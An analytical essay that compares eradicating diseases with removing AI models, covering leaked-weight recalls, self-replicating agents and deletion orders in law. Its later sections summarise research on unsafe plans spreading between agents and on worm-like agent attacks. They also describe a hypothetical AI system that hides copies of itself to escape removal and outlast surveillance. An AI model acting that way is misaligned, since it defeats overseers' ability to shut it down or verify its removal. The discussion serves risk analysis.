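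An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct to a room where Parker made telephone calls. Other experts disputed this, and a court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law. Hardly anyone doubts that the virus came from the laboratory, but nobody has established how it reached Parker. The laboratory was due to stop its smallpox work at the end of that year.

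A virus can also return worldwide after disappearing from people. The H1N1 type of influenza disappeared in 1957, when a new pandemic strain replaced it. In 1977 it reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Most of the people who fell ill were under about 26, because older people had been exposed to the virus before and still had some immunity.

The genes of the new virus were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly as it spreads, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed for more than 20 years should have been quite different. Almost all virologists therefore believe that the virus had spent those years frozen, most likely in a laboratory.

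They disagree about how the virus escaped. One explanation is a laboratory accident. The other is a vaccine trial in which either the live vaccine virus wasn't weakened enough or volunteers were deliberately exposed to test their protection. Chi-Ming Chu, an influenza researcher, reportedly told a colleague that the source was a trial involving several thousand military recruits. A trial would fit the virus's appearance in several places within a short time, but nobody has published records that would prove it. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied that their laboratories were responsible.

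Either origin has the same implication for extinction, since both require someone to have kept the virus. H1N1 then circulated for another 32 years, until a new pandemic strain displaced it in 2009. The Birmingham outbreak ended after two cases partly because smallpox spreads fairly slowly and has obvious symptoms. Influenza spreads before most people know they have it, so there was no realistic chance of containing it.

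### Why inventories fail

In mid-2014, workers clearing out a storage room at a government laboratory in Maryland found vials of freeze-dried material from the 1950s. Sixteen had smallpox labels or looked as if they might contain the virus. Tests at CDC found smallpox DNA in six of them, all with virus that could still infect cells. WHO reports that the samples belonged to three known strains and one previously unrecorded strain. CDC destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

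For decades, the American government's official position was that it kept smallpox virus only in Atlanta, and it presumably believed this. But an inventory lists only what people know they have. Freeze-dried virus needs no maintenance, so it can survive in storage after everyone who remembers putting it there has retired. Labels can also mislead. In 2021 a worker found vials marked "smallpox" in a freezer in Pennsylvania, but they contained the virus used in the vaccine.

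Finding every vial is much harder than finding most of them. Suppose that 50 forgotten vials remain, each in a different building, and that a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The searchers should expect to find 45. Their chance of finding all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about half a per cent. Even if the chance of finding each vial were 99 per cent, they would find all of them only about 60 per cent of the time.

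No waiting period would allow officials to certify that smallpox is extinct. Years without a case are good evidence that transmission has stopped, but a vial of the virus could sit in a freezer for 50 years without infecting anyone.

### Rinderpest

The closest thing to a serious attempt to get rid of a virus's laboratory stocks has involved rinderpest, a cattle plague that officials declared eradicated in 2011. The disease killed huge numbers of cattle and caused famines among people who depended on them. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) agreed that only approved, high-security laboratories should keep the virus, and asked everyone else to destroy it or send it to an approved laboratory.

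FAO (2024) counted 44 laboratories in 35 countries with rinderpest material in 2012, and 12 laboratories in 2024, seven of them approved. WOAH also counted 12 in 2025, eight of them approved. India's laboratory was approved that year, and the total may not have changed because that laboratory was already among the 12 counted in 2024. These counts depend on laboratories reporting what they have, so they could easily miss a forgotten vial, as could also happen with smallpox.

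Some scientists objected to destroying the rinderpest virus because its genetic information would be lost for good. In response, a policy called "sequence and destroy" was adopted, under which a laboratory sequences the genome of each sample, puts the data in a permanent archive and then destroys the sample. The Pirbright Institute in England led the first project and destroyed its stored samples in 2019. According to Drovers' *UK Destroys Remaining Samples of Rinderpest Virus*, these were most of the world's remaining samples, some dating from the 1950s. Pirbright is still an approved facility, and its role includes accepting virus from other countries for storage or destruction. France has since destroyed all its rinderpest material except vaccine.

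The exception for vaccine matters because rinderpest vaccine contains live, weakened rinderpest virus. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution for that year's assembly, treats vaccine strains, finished vaccine and the materials for making it as essential, and says that everything else, including virus from sick animals, should be destroyed. It lists eight facilities in seven countries, requires them to keep reducing their holdings and makes them pay for their own inspections. If every laboratory followed these rules, the dangerous field strains would be gone, but the virus would not be extinct in the Dahlem sense because the vaccine strains would remain.

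Vets have gone much further than the smallpox laboratories in destroying their stocks of virus. One likely reason is that rinderpest does not infect people, so governments worry less about an enemy using it and see less need to keep it for research on defences. The sequencing policy also removed one of the main scientific objections to destruction. Smallpox researchers have sequenced many of their samples too, but they say they still need the living virus to test drugs.

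### When the genome is known

A saved genome sequence is useful to future scientists, but it may also let someone recreate a virus after all the samples have been destroyed. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genome sequence, without using a natural sample of the virus. In 2005 an American team recreated the 1918 influenza virus, of which no live stock had survived. WHO's smallpox committee learned in 2016 that scientists had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The scientists published their paper in January 2018.

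The horsepox work was controversial because of its implications for smallpox. The researchers wanted a better vaccine, and horsepox is not a serious danger to people. Critics thought the benefit was too small to justify showing that scientists could make a virus of this family. In 2015, an expert group convened by WHO had already concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased.

WHO's rules forbid any attempt to produce live smallpox virus from DNA. No laboratory except the two official ones may have more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome as DNA. These rules are recommendations and have legal force only where governments write them into their own laws. They cover physical DNA but not the sequence data, which has been public since the 1990s. The rinderpest rules likewise count a full-length physical copy of the genome as virus material, but not a database entry. At the 2024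 meeting Russia asked for measures against illegal use of the published smallpox sequences. So many people have already copied the sequences that nobody can realistically delete them all.

Both sides in the debate over destroying the remaining smallpox stocks argue from the possibility of synthesizing the virus. According to Third World Network, the United States said in 2014 that it was too early to set a date for destruction, and pointed to the new threat from synthetic biology. If someone could make the virus, destroying the official stocks would give less protection. But less would also be lost, because scientists could recreate the virus if they had a compelling reason. WOAH makes this argument for destroying rinderpest stocks, noting that researchers could rebuild that virus from archived data.

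Some invented numbers show how much depends on the other risks. The annual chance of smallpox returning, which earlier stood as *h* in the formula for the value of eradication, is roughly the sum of three smaller chances:

h = official stocks + forgotten stocks + re-creation

Suppose these are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 per cent a year. Destroying the official stocks would cut the total by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent. If the chance of re-creation then tripled, the official stocks, if kept, would account for only about a tenth of the total. Nobody knows the real values. Destroying the stocks could still be worthwhile, because a frozen sample already exists, whereas recreating the virus would take rare skills and intent.

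Winter and Moss remark that synthesis makes the idea of extinction less clear. The Dahlem definition of extinction is still clear if it means only that no specimen exists now. Unlike the definition of eradication, it does not include the word "permanent". A virus could therefore be extinct one year and exist again the next, much as a company might delete an AI model and later train it again. Permanent extinction would also require that nobody could recreate the virus. For a virus with a published genome, that depends on what people are able and willing to do.

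### Guinea worm

Guinea worm would be a much simpler case. People get it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans infected with the worm's larvae. About a year later an adult worm, up to a metre long, comes out slowly and painfully through the skin, usually on the leg or foot. Many people put the limb in water to ease the burning, and the worm then releases new larvae. There is no vaccine or drug against it. Health workers keep infected people and animals away from ponds, treat the ponds to kill the crustaceans, and teach people to filter their water.

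No laboratory is known to keep a living stock of guinea worm that could start the disease again. Scientists keep dead specimens and have sequenced the genome, but nobody can build a worm from a sequence. The adults die after releasing their larvae, and the larvae soon die if nothing swallows them. Once the last infection ended, the species would die out, so eradication and extinction would happen at practically the same time. The extinction would be permanent, as far as anyone can now foresee.

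This is true only if "the last infection" includes infections in animals. In 1986, about 3.5 million people in 21 countries caught guinea worm. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* gives a provisional count of ten people for 2025. It also reports infected animals in six countries, and these animals have the same species of worm. The table combines these figures with the human cases by country reported by Newsday.

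| Country | Human cases, 2025 | Animal infections, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | 0 | 70 |
| Cameroon | 0 | 445 |
| Chad | 4 | 147 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 1 |
| Mali | 0 | 17 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 683 |

Human cases of Guinea worm fell by a third from 15 in 2024, but animal infections rose slightly from 664, the final figure in The Carter Center's *15 Human Cases of Guinea Worm Reported in 2024* (2025). Animals now account for almost 99 per cent of known infections. Cameroon had no human cases but nearly two-thirds of the infected animals, so anyone counting only human cases would have wrongly concluded that the campaign there was finished.

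When the international task force judged guinea worm eradicable in 1993, specialists believed that the worm needed human hosts. In 2012, health workers in Chad began to find many infected dogs. Dogs can catch the worm from raw fish or fish guts as well as from drinking water, and owners have to be persuaded to tie up dogs that seem healthy. Even so, the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026) reports that infections in Chad's dogs have fallen by 92 per cent since 2020, and those in Ethiopian baboons by 76 per cent. But wild animals are harder to reach than dogs, and infections in Cameroon are still rising.

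### A virus that disappeared by itself

Laboratories last confirmed a natural infection with influenza B/Yamagata in March 2020. B/Yamagata was one of two families of influenza B that had circulated for decades. It was already becoming less common when governments closed schools and borders to slow COVID-19, and those measures probably drove it extinct. The other family, B/Victoria, came back afterwards.

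Nobody set out to get rid of B/Yamagata, so even if it never returns, it will not count as eradicated. It is not extinct either, because laboratories and vaccine manufacturers have kept samples. WHO's advisers said in September 2023 that influenza vaccines no longer needed to include it. Removing it was especially sensible for the nasal-spray vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus and could in principle have put B/Yamagata back into circulation.

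Six years without a natural case is encouraging, particularly as laboratories test many influenza samples. But children born since 2020 have probably never encountered the virus, and the number of people without immunity grows every year. H1N1 returned in 1977 after a 20-year absence.

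## What would count as infection and disease for an AI system?

Epidemiologists count illnesses, infections and samples separately, so they can say that influenza B/Yamagata is missing from people but present in laboratories. The Dahlem goals can't be applied to an AI model until someone decides what to count.

*Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) traces epidemic models of computer viruses back to 1991 and applies them to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It likens attacks that spread between machines to measles, and attacks that reach many machines from one source, such as a tampered software update, to cholera, but does not claim that they are biologically equivalent. It also records whether a machine is infected separately from whether anyone has noticed, a distinction worth keeping for AI systems.

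### Harm, running copies and files

In one workable comparison, the disease is the harm a model does, the infection is a running copy outside its owner's control, the host is the computer, and the specimen is a stored weights file. If a woman steals a model and runs it at home to write detective stories, that is infection without disease, like most poliovirus infections. If she uses the model for fraud, her victims' losses are the disease. If she only keeps the file on a disk, she has a specimen.

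A file of model weights is not yet an infection, because it cannot run on its own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI agent as having replicated itself only if it has deployed a complete working replica, including the weights, application code and software environment.

"Outside its owner's control" is a broader condition than the one in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which requires that AI systems be outside *anyone's* control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The stolen copy would not meet that definition, because the thief controls it, but it is an infection in this comparison. For a model that its developer has released for anyone to download, "owner" has to include everyone who lawfully holds a copy, because otherwise every ordinary user would count as a case.

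AI can also do harm without any infection. For example, a fraudster may write letters with a chatbot on its developer's own website, without any copy having escaped. A government can try to control or eliminate that kind of harm, much as it can with a noninfectious disease like scurvy, but getting rid of escaped copies would not help. The table therefore covers only harm from uncontrolled copies, meaning copies outside their owners' control.

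| Goal | What it would mean for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Control | Harm from uncontrolled copies stays at a locally acceptable level |
| Elimination of disease | Uncontrolled copies do no new harm in a defined area, though some may be running there |
| Elimination of infection | No new uncontrolled copies start running in that area |
| Eradication | No new uncontrolled copies start running anywhere, permanently, and precautions can stop |
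| Extinction | No copy of the weights exists anywhere, stored or running |

### Vials in a freezer or spores in soil

If a stored file is a specimen, like a vial of smallpox virus in a guarded freezer, then people could eradicate a model without deleting every file. A model would be eradicated but not extinct, for example, if its developer withdrew it, made sure that nobody was running it and kept one copy in secure storage.

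Stored files might instead resemble tetanus spores in soil. Thwaites and Loan (2015), in *Eradication of tetanus*, explain that the spores resist heat and chemicals and germinate only where there is no oxygen, such as in a dirty wound. A weights file is similarly harmless until it is run on suitable hardware and software, and thousands of people may have one. Stored files would then be a reservoir that could restart infection at any time. Eradication would be impossible while the files survived, and the best available goal would be to eliminate disease and maintain precautions permanently. That can still be a good result. Britain had only seven cases of tetanus in 2013, even though the spores were still widespread.

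A model stored only on its developer's servers is like the vial, while one that thousands of strangers have downloaded is much more like the spores. A single leak can turn the first into the second, and nobody knows a reliable way to undo the spread.

The soil comparison also shows that a cluster of cases can occur without contagion. Thwaites and Loan describe 106 tetanus cases in Aceh, Indonesia, after the Indian Ocean tsunami and 139 after the 2005 earthquake in Kashmir. These clusters occurred because many people with little immunity were wounded at once, not because they infected one another. The number of uncontrolled copies of a model could jump in the same way if cheaper hardware or a convenient new program let many people run files they already had.

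Neither comparison is exact. Spores get into wounds by accident, but a stored file usually starts running because a person decides to run it, so laws and penalties can have some effect. But a running copy, unlike tetanus, might be able to spread by copying itself to other machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that an agent replicating outside the infrastructure it started on would have "no single off switch".

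A model that did both would combine a reservoir with transmission. If people start *m* uncontrolled copies a year from stored files, and each running copy leads to Rc more on average, the earlier formula for imported malaria gives a yearly total of

m + m × Rc/(1 − Rc) = m/(1 − Rc)

as long as Rc is below 1. With an *m* of 20 and an Rc of 0.5, there would be 40 new uncontrolled copies a year. Stopping all self-copying would reduce that to 20. To reach zero, people would also have to stop every restart from a file.

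### Which versions are the same model?

A campaign can go wrong when officials define the pathogen too narrowly, as happened with the type 2 polio vaccine. This problem is worse for AI models because they are easy to alter.

An exact copy is the easiest to identify. A program can calculate a *hash*, a short code derived from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a search for the original hash would miss any altered version.

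Compressed versions are common because they run on cheaper machines. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes if each weight uses 16 bits, but only 35 gigabytes if each uses 4. This compression rounds the weights, which changes most of them, but the model usually behaves much like the original, so for almost any purpose it would be odd to call it a different model.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, often on a small set of examples. It may teach the model to draft contracts, or it may remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A fine-tuned version is derived directly from the original weights, but it may be more dangerous than the original model or less dangerous.

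A developer can also train a new model on an older one's outputs, which is called *distillation*. The new model may differ in size and structure and contain none of the original weights. It still acquires some of the older model's abilities, so the two are related by behaviour rather than by descent from the same file.

*Tetanus in Romania* notes that the strains that cause tetanus carry a plasmid, a small separate piece of DNA, and produce the toxin. The target could therefore be the whole species or only the strains that make the toxin. Similarly, the target for an AI model could be everything that descends from the original weights or everything that has the dangerous ability.

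An AI agent has several parts, which complicates the question further. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a *harness* that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a *scaffold* that supplies tools and sometimes a memory. Someone could move an agent's instructions and memory to another company's model. The resulting agent might pursue the same task with the same notes but none of the first model's weights.

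As an invented example, suppose a stolen model has spread and investigators somehow manage to count everything related to it. They find 40 exact copies running, 25 compressed versions, 30 fine-tuned versions, 5 models trained on its outputs and 12 agents that continue its work using a different model. Each row of the table adds one category to those counted in the row above.

| What counts as the same model | Running copies that must reach zero |
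|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 40 |
| Compressed versions too | 65 |
| Fine-tuned versions too | 95 |
| Models trained on its outputs too | 100 |
| Agents with its instructions and memory too | 112 |

If officials counted only exact copies, they could stop 40, announce success and leave 72 related systems running. The last clause of the Dahlem definition is also a good check here. If people would still need the same precautions after the announcement, officials defined the model too narrowly. Suppose the worry was that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The count should then include every version that can still do so, whatever its hash, and could reasonably leave out a distilled model that never acquired the ability. But if an unrelated model has the same ability, people will still need the precautions after this one is removed, however broadly officials define it.

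### Infection as a plan

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats infection as a change in how an agent behaves during one session, while its weights stay the same. One agent comes up with an unsafe plan, which the paper calls a mutation. Other agents read the plan in a message or shared file and adopt it.

Wu and colleagues tested one step of this process in 20 scenarios. Agents first did normal tasks, and carried out a prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of cases, depending on the model set-up. The researchers then gave the agents an unfinished record of unsafe work, written by a modified model, and told them to continue. The rate rose to 40 to 95 per cent, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked directly for the same harm. This is good evidence that agents that rarely start harmful work may still continue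 it. It does not show that a plan would keep spreading from agent to agent without help, and the researchers do not claim this.

On this account, the unsafe plan is the pathogen and the model is part of the host. Deleting the weights to stop a plan would be like slaughtering a herd to stop a cattle plague, and it might not work. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) points out that strategies can pass through text, code and files between agents with no common lineage, so a plan could survive in a different model. A campaign against a stolen model should therefore count copies, while a campaign against a dangerous plan should count the agents following it. Eliminating either one could leave the other unaffected.

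### Where the comparison breaks

Viruses mutate as they spread. The 1977 influenza strain lacked the mutations virologists would have expected, which led them to conclude that it had probably been stored in a freezer. Exact copies of a model's weights are identical no matter when they were made, so the weights cannot show who copied them from whom. They also don't weaken with age. Disks eventually fail, but the weights can be copied to a new disk before then without any loss.

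Computers do not become immune by recovering. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, models each cleaned agent as open to infection again. If infected agents pass on the infection at a rate β in a population where almost everyone is susceptible, and operators clean them at a lower rate γ, the infected share settles at

1 − γ/β

When β is twice γ, half the agents are infected at any time, indefinitely. A measles epidemic, by contrast, eventually runs short of people to infect. Installing a security patch is a little like vaccination, but it protects only against the weakness it fixes.

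The comparison is also misleading because many people want copies of AI models, while almost nobody wants smallpox or guinea worm. People download released models to write software, study languages and do research, and most of them are breaking no law. Getting rid of a released model would take something useful from them.

Finally, a capable AI system might act against its own removal. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but they cannot learn that a campaign is ending and wait it out. *Interactive Alignment* acknowledges this limit in its comparison of AI agents to bacterial colonies, and suggests thinking of insurgents as well. Gruetzemacher imagines a hypothetical system that leaves hidden copies of itself to restart when the authorities relax. The earlier calculation for a disease assumed that surveillance has the same chance of detecting continuing transmission every year. If an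 AI system can hide while people are looking, that chance may be close to zero, and ten years without a detection would be very weak evidence that the system is gone.

### "Eradication" in computer security

Security specialists use the word "eradication" for work on a much smaller scale. In the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), NIST, the American standards institute, describes what an organisation should do after a break-in. The organisation first contains the intruder, for example by disconnecting a machine. The next step is eradication, which includes deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and fixing the weaknesses the intruder used. Staff need to find every affected machine "within the organization", though eradication can sometimes be skipped.

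In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new version drops the old cycle of separate phases because serious incidents are now frequent and recovery can take months. It keeps eradication as a step after containment, still limited to one organisation. It suggests that staff consider how long an eradication measure will last, whereas the Dahlem definition requires a permanent result. It also tells organisations to expect another incident.

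In the Dahlem terms, this is closest to elimination of infection in a very small area, with continued measures against its return. Even that overstates the result, because cleaning up after one intruder does not show that new infections have stayed at zero. The difference matters a great deal for stolen weights, because a company could remove every trace of a thief from its servers and truthfully report that it had eradicated the incident while strangers kept downloading its model. The 2012 guide uses the category "Not Recoverable" for incidents in which someone steals sensitive data and posts it publicly.

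Gruetzemacher applies the security vocabulary to AI systems that have escaped human control. He takes his sequence of steps from other recent work on loss of control, and notes that it closely matches the one in the 2012 guide, which NIST had already replaced. He calls one step "Eradication/Threat Neutralization", and here it applies to a system that may be running in many countries. He also argues that authorities must finish this step before they lift containment, because otherwise the danger will return. This brings his meaning closer to the Dahlem one, in which eradication allows measures to stop. A security engineer and an epidemiologist could both approve a plan to "eradicate" a rogue AI system but expect quite different results.

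### Four tests for any goal

A goal for an AI model, whatever it is called, should pass four tests. The first is a clear definition of the model, because what counts as one AI model is much less obvious than what counts as smallpox. The other three draw on the indicators of eradicability that Dowdle reports: an effective intervention, which makes the goal reachable; a practical diagnostic tool, which makes it possible to verify; and the absence of a reservoir, which makes it easier to reach and maintain.

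| Test | What to ask | A goal that had trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people define it? | Would two people who knew all the facts agree on whether the goal had been met? | Eradicating type 2 polio, when officials counted only the wild virus |
| Can they reach it? | Do they have tools that work in practice, and the money and authority to use them everywhere they need to? | Eradicating malaria in the 1950s and 1960s |
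| Can they verify it? | If something remained, would a search be likely to find it? | Making the smallpox virus extinct, when vials can lie forgotten |
| Can they keep it? | What could undo the result, and who would go on preventing that? | Eliminating measles in the United States |

A goal can pass some of these tests and fail others. A company might delete the last copy of a model in the world but be unable to prove it, or it might prove the deletion and later train the same model again.

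## Which goals make sense for copies of model weights?

Which goals make sense depends mostly on whether anyone can list all the copies. A developer that has never released a model may know every disk that holds it. Once strangers have the file, nobody can list every copy, and the more ambitious goals soon become unrealistic.

### Weights that only the developer has

Suppose a company has eight copies of a model on its own servers and backup disks, and a record of where each one is. The record also covers compressed and fine-tuned versions, so it is clear what counts as the model. Nobody outside the company is running it, so there is no infection in the sense used here and no harm from uncontrolled copies.

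The company has therefore already reached the level that control and both kinds of elimination require. Strictly speaking, it has not eliminated anything, because it had no cases to bring to zero. But its position is much like that of a country after elimination. It has to keep up its security as long as the files exist, because a single theft could undo the result.

Eradication becomes a sensible goal when the company retires the model, deletes seven of the copies and locks the last one away. Outsiders could then ignore the model, but they would have to rely on the company's assurance that no copy had already left.

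To achieve extinction, the company would also have to delete the eighth copy. That would take minutes, whereas governments have been postponing the destruction of the last laboratory stocks of smallpox virus since 1999. It is harder to know whether there were only eight copies. An engineer may have made a ninth to test a new server and forgotten about it.

| Goal for weights held only by the developer | Can people define it? | Can they reach it? | Can they verify it? | Can they keep it? |
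|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Already there | Mostly, from security records | While security holds |
| Elimination of disease | Yes | Already there | Mostly, from security records | While security holds |
| Elimination of infection | Yes | Already there | Mostly, from security records | While security holds |
| Eradication | Yes | Yes, by retiring the model | Only by trusting the company's records | While someone guards the last copy |
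| Extinction | Yes | Yes, by deleting every copy | For listed copies only | Yes for the exact file, but not for its abilities |

### Three attempted recalls

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which has people downloading a file also send pieces of it to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models.

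Meta responded with takedown requests. In one of them, on 20 March, it asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project with a script for downloading the weights (Meta, 2023). Meta alleged that most copies of the project also infringed its copyright, so GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. This removed copies of a downloading tool but didn't affect the weights already on people's disks.

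The notice's legal basis was also untested. The project's owner posted it on GitHub and asked for help drafting a reply arguing that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was warning users not to upload the weights. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how it was responding to the model's "unrestrained availability" (Hawley 2023). Six weeks later Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which left it little reason to pursue the old copies.

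In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours because they had forgotten to test whether it produced abusive text. Android Authority (2024) quotes their apology. Several people who had already downloaded the model put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet".

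The hosting company OctoAI put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew the model, and kept offering it to customers afterward. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it was a fine-tuned version of another model, Mixtral, so a search for the name "WizardLM-2" would have missed this copy.

The best-documented recall is that of VibeVoice, which Microsoft released on 25 August 2025. It turns a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four realistic voices. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a page in the public index of Python software, includes a dated log of the recall. On 4 September, Microsoft deleted the larger version, with about 7 billion weights, from Hugging Face and took the code off GitHub. The log's writer had kept copies of both and reposted them the same day.

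Microsoft reopened the GitHub page without the code on 5 September and said that people had used VibeVoice in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". According to the log, Microsoft also promised to keep the page disabled until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". It could not realistically meet that condition once other people had the files. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) now mentions only that the company removed the code.

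People then copied the copies. Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* traces its version to an upload made on 4 September, and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* acknowledges the same uploader. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* offers the model in a compressed format, so a search for the original file's hash would not find it. Microsoft also continued to distribute a smaller version. GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, which mirrors the company's documentation, marks the large model as "Disabled" but still links to the small one.

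Microsoft had less legal power over these copies than Meta had claimed over LLaMA, because it had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to redistribute the software. In *VibeVoice-7B*, LeeAeron cites the licence as permission to share the weights and invites any rights holder who disagrees to complain to Hugging Face.

| Model | What came down | How long it had been available | Where copies reappeared or remained |
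|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Repositories on GitHub | Over two weeks after the leak | BitTorrent and private disks |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | A few hours | GitHub, Hugging Face and a commercial host |
| VibeVoice, 2025 | The large model's weights and the code | About ten days | Hugging Face and PyPI |

Nobody knows how many copies of any of these models exist. LeeAeron's page showed 64 downloads in a month, but this does not mean 64 new copies. A person may download a file five times and keep none of them, or download it once and give it to 20 colleagues. A recall may temporarily increase the number of copies, because the announcement prompts people to save the file before it disappears.

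A website that hosts models faces the same difficulty as a developer. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified model whose creator had marketed it for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found similar ones still online. Other sites exist specifically to keep models available despite removals. One of them, Pirate Face, distributes open models through BitTorrent (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*).

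### The five goals after a leak or release

Control is still a reasonable goal once the public has copies. Takedowns make a model harder to find, which discourages people who are only mildly interested in misusing it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that making the result available on a mass scale is different. His point supports removing dangerous versions even when some people will keep them. None of the three recalls included measurements of misuse before and after, so we don't know how much they helped.

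Measuring the harm is hard because victims seldom know which model was involved. To make this easier, Microsoft added a spoken disclaimer to every VibeVoice recording and an inaudible watermark that outsiders could check, according to the documentation that LeeAeron reposted. Investigators could then tell a scam call made with VibeVoice from one made with another program. But anyone with the code can try to remove these features, and serious fraudsters have the strongest reason to.

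Eliminating the harm is realistic only if the harm is narrow, because no single fix exists for broad harms such as fraud or propaganda. Suppose a leaked model is dangerous mainly because it can exploit one weakness in hospital software. If every hospital in a country installs the fix, that harm could fall to zero there even while people continue to run the model.

A company could eliminate infection on its own network by checking its machines and blocking downloads. This would be much harder for a country. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can run a released model on their own hardware, where its developer has little insight into what they do with it. A government has the same problem unless it searches homes. Copies are also very easy to import. The compressed 70-billion-weight model described earlier is 35 gigabytes,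 which takes about 47 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second.

Eradication is unachievable because stored files can be used to restart running copies indefinitely. Extinction is even less likely, because a search for every stored file would probably miss some, as would a search for forgotten smallpox vials. If 1,000 people had saved a model, and each had a 99 per cent chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that no copies were left would be about one in 23,000.

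| Goal for leaked or released weights | Can people define it? | Can they reach it? | Can they verify it? | Can they keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes, once someone sets an acceptable level of harm | Yes, for many harms | Partly, because the source of a harm is often unclear | With continued effort |
| Elimination of disease | Yes | Only for narrow harms | Partly | Until someone finds a new way to do the harm |
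| Elimination of infection | Yes, if lawful users do not count as cases | On one organisation's network, but probably not in a country | On that network | Until someone brings the file back |
| Eradication | Only after deciding which versions count | No known way | No | No, while stored files survive |
| Extinction | Yes, for an exact file | No known way | No | Probably, if anyone ever reached it |

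### What the law asks for

The law has gone furthest towards extinction in privacy cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has ordered several companies to delete models and the data used to build them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces this remedy to the Cambridge Analytica case, which concerned data from Facebook users. It also describes the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had kept users' pictures after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos.

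In 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a diet app for children. The companies had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental permission. The settlement required them to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, concerned facial recognition in its shops. Mintz (2024) quotes the proposed order, which covered all "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from customers' images. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them.

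The goal of these FTC orders is extinction, but mainly within one company. They usefully define the target by descent, so a fine-tuned version counts even though its hash is new. They would do little about a leaked model, since the FTC usually aims to stop a company from benefiting from data it should not have had.

The FTC may now be less keen on deletion. Mintz reports that in July 2023 a senior official called deletion a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador described such remedies as "viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported his remarks on the day the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014.

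Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" separately. Withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure aimed at getting a system back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Another article lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall that model.

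Withdrawal is a form of control, because it slows the supply of new copies and leaves existing ones alone. Recall is closer to elimination of infection, since it is meant to stop use in the EU. But returning a file accomplishes little if the sender keeps a copy. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it would not cover a hobbyist with a copy at home. Both terms describe a measure's aim, so a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense without stopping every copy.

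California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training and every running copy of the model or its derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the comparison with disease, escaped copies are the infections, and a full shutdown would not have covered them. The limit was fair to developers, who can't switch off other people's computers, but it made "full" misleading. A later California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It has no shutdown requirement, but it requires developers to report serious incidents, including thefts of weights that lead to death or injury.

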